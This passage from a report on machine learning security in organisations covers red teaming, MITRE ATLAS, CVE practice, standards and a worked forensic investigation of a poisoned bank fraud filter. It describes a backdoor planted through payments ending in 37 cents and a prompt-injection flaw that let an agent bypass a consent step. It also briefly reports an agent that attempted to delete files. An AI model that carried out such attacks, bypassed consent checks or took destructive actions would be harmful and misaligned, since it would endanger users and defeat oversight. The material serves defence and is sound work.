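The main obstacles were organisational. Ren and colleagues describe resistance and inertia, and say that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release. They recommend red teaming throughout development. If developers test an agent only just before launch and find that it has too much access, they have little time to redesign it and may add another rule to the prompt instead.

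Red teamers also disagree about what to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, says that red teaming should imitate real attacks on complete systems. It acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no agreed scope or criteria, and many tests focus on the model and neglect the product around it.

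The bank has to test its own product even if the provider has tested the model thoroughly. A test of the model alone can show whether it will write abusive replies, but not whether a customer's email could make the agent send out account records, because that depends on the tools and permissions the bank has added.

### Twelve professionals and a statistical error

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, one of whom recommended "hiring attackers to attempt to break the system". The paper appeared in February 2026, but the researchers recruited some participants in March 2023, with posters at a Women in Cybersecurity conference. They recruited the others through a message board for graduates of their university.

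The questionnaire listed four kinds of attack on neural networks, none of which was prompt injection. Five of the eight respondents who had worked with neural networks chose poisoning. Of all 12 respondents, five had encountered a security problem in a machine learning project, but their descriptions included encryption in embedded devices and access to private information, so not all of the problems were attacks on models.

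The link that Kakkad and colleagues report between a security background and concern depends on two published values, 0.017 and 0.035, that are not p-values. Each is only the probability of the observed answers, given the totals. To get a p-value, Fisher's exact test adds to this the probability of every other pattern of answers that has the same totals and is no more likely than the observed one.

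| Education in security | "Extremely relevant" | "Moderately relevant" | "Relevant" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

These 12 answers can be assigned to 12 people in 3,960 ways. Any of the seven people in the first row could have given the single "extremely relevant" answer, and the answers in the second row can be arranged in 20 ways, so this pattern accounts for 7 × 20 = 140 of the 3,960 assignments, or 0.035. The other patterns that are no more likely than this one account for 145, so the p-value is 285/3,960, or about 0.07.

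The next table shows the results of the full test on the answer counts in the paper's appendix. The row for machine learning education is less certain because the appendix labels its counts with a different question.

| Background | Published value | Actual p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |
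| Machine learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |

None of the six results is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and security education and machine learning education have the same value. Some of the published values also contain arithmetic errors. For privacy education, the paper reports 0.001, but its formula gives 0.18.

It is also unclear whether the test measures concern. The question named in the paper is whether machine learning is essential today, but the answers in the appendix are about how relevant security is to machine learning. Someone can consider security relevant without worrying about an attack. Only one of the seven people with security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without it, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the first group was more concerned.

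With 12 people, one answer can change the result. Comparing "extremely relevant" with all other answers gives a p-value of 0.22, but this would fall to 0.045 if the one person with security education who chose "extremely relevant" had chosen "moderately relevant" instead. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive can also reach 26%. The study is compatible with a link between security background and concern, but provides almost no evidence for one.

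In a second study, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students two hacking exercises of 15 minutes each. Twelve students solved the easier one, but none solved the harder one, which was to poison a bakery's chatbot that learned from its users. After the exercises, more students than before rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether the exercises affected the systems the students later built.

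### Older problems with newer systems

The newer studies mostly recruited people who already worked on agent risks or had strong reasons to think about permissions, so they can't show whether awareness has improved since 2020. The earlier warning about self-reported knowledge still applies. In the questionnaire by Salerno and colleagues, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The two groups were different, so the contrast is only suggestive. Several interviewees understood the output they could see but not how the agent chose its actions or used their data.

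Ownership of security remains a problem even among developers who know the risks. The IBM developers were reluctant to do protective work that they considered outside their responsibilities, or that delayed a product or made it less useful. They prioritized risks that threatened performance, adoption or clients' needs. Some developers in the earlier interviews had also left dealing with attacks to other teams. However, IBM's cybersecurity team had examined one agent closely enough to flag its attempt to delete files, while the banking developer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had never worked with the security team on a project.

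Trust in providers also persists. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57 per cent of respondents were more willing to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Builders also depend on providers for stability. Pan and colleagues found that a new model could disrupt an agent designed around the old one, and that one team kept older models running for this reason. A bank could delay an upgrade that makes its model harder to fool, because the upgrade might break something else.

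In 2020, customers of machine learning services assumed that the provider took care of security. That assumption is harder to defend now that OpenAI has said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Narisetty and colleagues report. A provider can train its model to ignore more malicious instructions. But a bank that uses the model in an email agent knows, unlike the provider, that the agent never has a good reason to send account records to a new address, and it can block that action without changing the model.

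## What organisations asked for and what now exists

After their 2020 interviews, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed twelve things that companies had for ordinary software but lacked for machine learning. They used Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle as their model, which Microsoft developed in response to the CodeRed worm. The worm spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 because of an error in a single line of code. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while developers and security experts fixed known flaws together, and it later turned this work into a standard procedure. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, but the two products differed in other ways too, so the procedure may not explain the whole reduction.

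A bank can't fix a fraud filter the way Microsoft fixed its server, because the weakness that lets a fraud pass as an honest payment lies in the filter's parameters as a whole, not in a single line of code. By October 2026, companies could get much of what they needed to describe attacks and fix the software around a model, but far less of what they needed to inspect or repair the model itself. In the table, "met" means that an organisation can get something adequate, whether or not many do.

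| Gap in 2020 | Counterpart in ordinary software | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository of attacks | ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods | Met |
| Secure coding guidance | Rules for writing safe Python, Java or C | Partly met |
| Code analysis | Tools that search a program for flaws, with or without running it | Partly met |
| Logging | Records of security events, such as the start of a program | Partly met |
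| Detection | Detection rules in a format that analysts can share | Partly met |
| Automated testing | Security checks that run whenever a developer changes the code | Partly met |
| Red teaming | Authorised attacks by a separate team | Met |
| Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders inspect a company's source code | Unmet |
| Tracking and scoring | A CVE number for each flaw and a severity score out of ten | Partly met |
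| Response playbooks | Prepared steps for containing an attack such as ransomware | Partly met |
| Forensics | Methods for finding the root cause on an infected machine | Unmet |
| Repair | Regular patches, such as Microsoft's on "Patch Tuesday" | Partly met |

### Help for people who build models

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to register attacks on machine learning in ATT&CK, so that security analysts could look up every kind of attack in one place. MITRE instead built a separate catalogue, ATLAS, modelled on ATT&CK. It grew from 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE ATLAS release notes, 2021) to 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, reports 84 techniques in the November 2025 edition. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*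 (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and that 16 companies, including five banks, contributed to the latest phase of work.

MITRE has gained contributors and extended ATLAS to cover agents, so this growth doesn't show that criminals use more techniques than before. MITRE also records how strong the evidence for each technique is. It labels a technique "feasible", for example, if it has worked in a research or academic setting. A bank with little time can leave those techniques for later, which partly answers the complaint that researchers study attacks that criminals don't use.

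Analysts still have to search two catalogues. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), but the AI-enabled techniques presumably concern attackers who use AI, not attacks on models.

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for secure coding examples, both good and bad, sorted by how much damage a mistake would do. Most of the guidance published since then consists of principles and lists of risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a well-known list of web vulnerabilities, has a similar top ten for applications built on language models. CWE, the public catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for prompt injection. The entry, as copied in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers applications that don't distinguish between trusted and untrusted input. No developer can make a language model fully separate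 the two, so the best available advice is to limit what the model can do.

Tools that test a model by attacking it already existed in 2020, including CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted such tools to also cover model stealing, model inversion and membership inference, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox now covers all three. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, has improved mainly at finding ordinary flaws. Some file formats for saved models can hold code that runs when someone opens the file, and free scanners look for it. These scanners would not find a backdoor in the bank's filter, because the backdoor consists of ordinary-looking parameters.

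The 2020 paper proposed a test for logging that needs no special product. A company carries out the attacks it fears most on its own system and checks whether the logs show them. The bank could send 500 trial payments from a test account and ask an analyst to find them in the logs. If the logs contain only the final decisions, not scores or account numbers, the analyst will probably fail, and the bank will know what to add.

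Sharing detection methods is harder. Security analysts write rules for ordinary attacks in a common format called Sigma, so one analyst's discovery can protect many companies. Vectra AI notes that ATLAS is available in STIX, a format that security products can read. STIX can describe evasion by repeated queries, but not specify how many queries are suspicious. Fifty similar payments in an hour might be alarming at a small shop, whereas a translation service receives thousands of similar sentences. Companies may therefore have to set their own limits even if they share the rest of a rule.

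### Tests before release

With automated testing, the bank would attack its filter after every retraining and stop the release if too many attacks succeeded. Suppose 12 of 200 altered payments get past the old version and 18 of a fresh 200 get past the new one. The success rate has risen from 6% to 9%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Ordinary software tests usually pass or fail, so a team used to them may block a harmless update or approve a worse one. The bank could reduce this problem by testing many more payments and using the same ones each time.

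Free tools for testing language models include Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, which send attack prompts automatically. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE code that imitates prompt injection against a company's chatbot and lets the tester choose the model. In May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release the code and to connect it to Caldera, its software for imitating attackers.

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company with an AI red team, Facebook. Companies can now hire an AI red team. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey of 50 AI security providers, most based in the UK. Penetration testing was among their three most common services for every phase of an AI system's life. Services for the last phase, when a company retires a model, were more limited or experimental.

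The 2020 paper is only partly right that red teaming helps to assess how likely an attack is. A red team can find out that an attack on the bank's filter takes two people three days, which makes it more plausible than one that takes six months. But it can't find out how many criminals will try, so the bank still lacks the probability it needs to decide whether a defence is worth its cost.

Of the three deployment gaps, the least progress has been made on transparency centres. Kaspersky and Huawei opened centres where visitors could inspect their source code. Siva Kumar and colleagues imagined similar inspections of machine learning platforms, cloud services and the models inside devices such as phones. But a visitor who reads all the parameters of a fraud filter will not be able to tell whether it lets through payments ending in 37 cents. An attacker who saw the parameters could also use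 them to compute evasion attacks.

An independent assessment is the nearest substitute. The European standards body ETSI has a specification for checking whether AI systems meet its security baseline. An assessor can confirm that the bank tests its filter and keeps proper records. This is useful to customers, but it doesn't prove that the filter has no backdoor.

### Does a model's weakness get a number?

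A flaw found in ordinary software gets a CVE number and usually a severity score. A flaw in Internet Explorer in 2020, for example, scored 7.5 out of ten. Companies can then check whether they run the affected version. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted a similar system for machine learning, but said it was unclear how to score such flaws.

NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks but not models. It considers a model's susceptibility to adversarial examples a statistical property that developers have to address when they design the application. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it would avoid some unwelcome entries under this policy. The argument is still sound for weaknesses that nearly all models share, because a bank would learn nothing new from an entry saying that a model can be fooled.

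The argument against giving models CVE numbers is weaker for a backdoor in one particular model file. Such a backdoor affects specific versions and can be fixed by replacing the file, so a bank that downloaded the model would benefit from having a CVE number to look up. NVIDIA would leave tampered models to supply chain security instead. The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE numbers. The working group that wrote it said most problems arose in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

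One recent entry shows how well the system works for applications. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package that lets agents carry out actions. One tool in the package runs code, but a person has to consent first. An attacker could write a prompt that made the agent call this tool through a second tool, with a setting that turned off the consent request. Installing version 0.8.5 stops the attack from bypassing the consent step, though the model might be just as easy to trick.

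Such entries are a small part of the total. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 flaws disclosed from 2021 to 2025. The system identified 1.05% as ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain and 0.52%, or about 670, as related to attacks on AI itself. The 0.52% figure is easily distorted by errors because such flaws are so rare. If the system wrongly gave that label to just one in 200 of the unrelated flaws, those errors would account for about 630 of the 670 entries.

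A separate collection, the AI Vulnerability Database, seems to have stalled. It had 40 public vulnerability entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Severity scoring is further behind. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a scoring method and lists more than 120 AI vulnerabilities in 29 groups, but scores only those with incident data. Model stealing often goes unnoticed, so a method like this could leave a serious weakness unscored. The list also includes voice cloning and phishing messages written with AI, which are not flaws in a company's own model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, uses six categories. Companies can't compare severity scores until people agree on what to score.

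The people who assign CVE numbers also have more work. At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) heard that AI tools were finding so many software flaws that checking and numbering them had become harder. Disputes over whether a model's behaviour counts as a flaw will take time away from this work.

### Investigating and repairing a poisoned filter

An incident responder has to find out how far an attack has spread and then contain it. Containing ransomware means disconnecting the infected machines. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that a company can't disconnect a model as easily if other systems depend on its answers.

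Some help now exists. The American cyber security agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, mainly to explain how companies can share information about AI incidents with the agency and each other. MITRE now publishes quick analyses of new threats. In one, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE group, mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The group looked for techniques that attackers had to rely on, since blocking one can stop several attacks. Neither kind of document explains how to repair a poisoned model, so a bank would have to write its own procedure.

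Suppose a gang opens 60 accounts and makes 50 small purchases from each at one small merchant, all for amounts ending in 37 cents. Nobody disputes them, so the bank labels all 3,000 as honest and adds them to the six million payments it uses to train its fraud filter. The gang then uses stolen cards to make large purchases that also end in 37 cents, and 40 customers complain.

To confirm the cause of the errors, an analyst changes only the cents in the 40 payments and scores them again on a copy of the filter. If the copy blocks 35 of them, the mark let most of them through. The analyst can do this only if the bank stored the full payments and the exact version of the filter that scored them.

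To contain the damage, the bank sends every marked payment to its staff to check. This takes minutes to set up and affects few honest customers. The bank also searches its logs for marked payments that nobody has disputed yet, and checks whether it trained any other models on the same data. It could return to an older version of the filter, but that version would miss newer types of fraud.

To find the harmful records, the analyst scores the 40 payments on earlier versions of the filter. If the March version blocks them and the April version doesn't, the records probably entered the data in between. The analyst then searches for the mark and finds the 3,000 purchases. To test whether they caused the problem, the bank trains one filter without them and another without 3,000 randomly chosen honest payments. If only the first filter blocks the frauds, the purchases were the cause. Without the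 second filter, the bank couldn't rule out that any retraining would have had the same effect.

A merchant whose most popular product costs 9.37 euros could have created the same pattern by accident, and the filter's parameters can't show whether it was an attack. If all 60 accounts were opened in the same week and used from the same few phones, the bank has good evidence of a plan. Fraud investigators already know how to look for such links.

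**Checking the repair.** Siva Kumar and colleagues asked how to tell whether a patched model works as well as the old one and no longer has the weakness. The bank can measure accuracy on recent payments as usual. It can also take 300 known frauds and score each with and without the mark. If the new filter blocks 270 with the mark and 271 without it, the mark has lost its effect.

This removes only one backdoor from the filter. With 100 possible cent endings, 20,000 merchants, 24 hours and 200 countries, there are 9.6 billion possible marks, and a gang could also use other features. Retraining would not help much against evasion either. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another trained on similar data, so the methods a fraudster used against the old filter may also work on the repaired one.

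Most of this investigation relies on date-stamped copies of the data, saved versions of the filter and detailed logs, which the bank can start keeping today without any new research. If the bank rents the filter, it can still confirm the effect of the mark and set up the manual check, but only the provider can search the training data and retrain. Even the provider would hesitate to retrain a large language model from scratch because of the cost.

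Forensics is "unmet" in the table because the analyst in this example was lucky that the frauds shared an obvious feature, which let a simple search find the records. If the gang had used clean-label poisoning with no visible mark, the bank would have had nothing to search for. Researchers have published methods that trace a wrong answer back to groups of training records, but incident responders have no standard procedure that uses them.

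### Standards and legal duties

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a code of practice for AI security in 2024. It received 123 responses, of which 80% supported its plan for a code followed by a global standard. Support for each of the 12 proposed principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents also asked for help putting the code into practice, and DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from a co-leader of OWASP's list for language models.

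ETSI built on the code in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, adopted on 8 December 2025. The document has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. Several match gaps on the 2020 list, such as testing, monitoring and regular security updates. The principles on tracking assets and documenting data and models would give the bank's analyst much of what the investigation needs. The last principle, on disposing of data and models, could hinder the investigation if the bank deletes old versions too soon.

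National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. This deadline did not oblige companies to follow the standard. The UK code is voluntary too, and a standard like ETSI's usually binds a company only when a contract or law refers to it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the government would soon update the code to match. In July, DSIT still described the update as forthcoming.

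Article 15 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection, including measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality where these are relevant. The Act treats systems that judge a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for fraud detection. A bank could therefore be legally required to protect its credit-scoring model from evasion but not, under this article, its fraud filter, although criminals probably have more to gain from fooling the filter.

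The EU has postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Surveys from before those dates can't show whether the law changes what companies do.

### What developers asked for later

The developers Mink and colleagues interviewed in 2023 wanted defences in the tools they already used. P01 would look for a ready-made Python package, and P13 would first try the functions in Google Cloud. P10 thought a mention in a popular library such as TensorFlow would also make more people aware of the attacks.

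For language models, cloud companies have partly met this request. Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields check text for signs of prompt injection, and a developer can add them without retraining anything. But attackers can often get past them, like other text filters, by rewording the attack. A developer with a fraud filter has fewer ready-made options, because someone still has to decide which changes to a payment an attacker could make.

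Mink and colleagues recommend that companies name someone responsible for dealing with attacks on models. They also suggest security "champions", enthusiastic members of a machine learning team who raise the subject with colleagues and keep in touch with the security team. Studies of ordinary software development have found that champions improve a team's security habits. Nobody in the interviews had tried this for machine learning, so the benefit there is a reasonable guess. Because a champion may lack the skill to build a defence, Mink and colleagues also recommend an expert role. Companies that can't afford an expert could train a member of the security team in machine learning.

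A champion without time or authority could make matters worse, because other developers may assume that the champion is handling attacks, much as some interviewees assumed that the security team was. Mink and colleagues therefore want companies to assign specific tasks and set aside time for them. At the bank, for example, one person might have to approve each new version of the filter after reading its attack test results.

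They recommend lightweight monitoring before any defence that changes the model, because monitoring reduces accuracy only slightly and shows whether a company needs further defences. This suits a bank that doesn't know how often criminals attack its filter. However, stored queries may contain customers' private data, so the bank would have to protect them too.

The paper recommends that universities teach attacks and defences in compulsory introductory courses, with practical work on real systems. Judging by the interviewees who had studied the subject, a course based mainly on reading papers would probably not be enough. Plenty of free teaching material is available, including the case studies in ATLAS. The interviews and surveys don't show how many degree programmes require the subject.

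### Who uses any of this

The best figures on uptake come from companies that sell security. In DSIT's survey of 50 AI security providers, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 92% had heard of the UK code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard. Just under half knew each in detail, and 50% referred to them when creating or selling services.

These figures probably overstate how well known the code is. The interviewers named it before asking about it, which makes people more likely to say they recognise it, and companies that ignore government guidance have less reason to answer a government survey. The figures are also weak evidence about the providers' customers. A bank, for example, may not follow the standard even if it buys a test from a company that knows it well.

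Around half of providers said that customers who showed little interest thought their existing security was enough or underestimated the risk. Seventy per cent said more demand would encourage them to expand their services, and 51% said legislation would. These answers fit what developers told Mink and colleagues, but sellers are likely to blame their customers' ignorance before their own prices. Some of those customers may have considered the risk and sensibly decided not to buy.

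There is less evidence from the organisations that deploy AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes in its summary of a workshop on the UK code that many organisations, including some already using AI, reported minimal awareness of AI-specific risks during the consultation. DSIT's national survey found that 24% of businesses using or considering AI had practices to manage its risks, but those practices may be unrelated to the code.

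The published evidence that organisations use ATLAS is mostly a list of contributors. The 16 companies that worked on it presumably use it, but they include large banks and security firms that are unlike most businesses. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) put the catalogue in the "Assess" category of the consultancy's guide to new technology, which is for technologies worth exploring. The guide has separate categories for those ready for a trial or for general adoption. This is one consultancy's opinion, but it suggests that the catalogue was still new to many software teams, although security specialists had had it for years.
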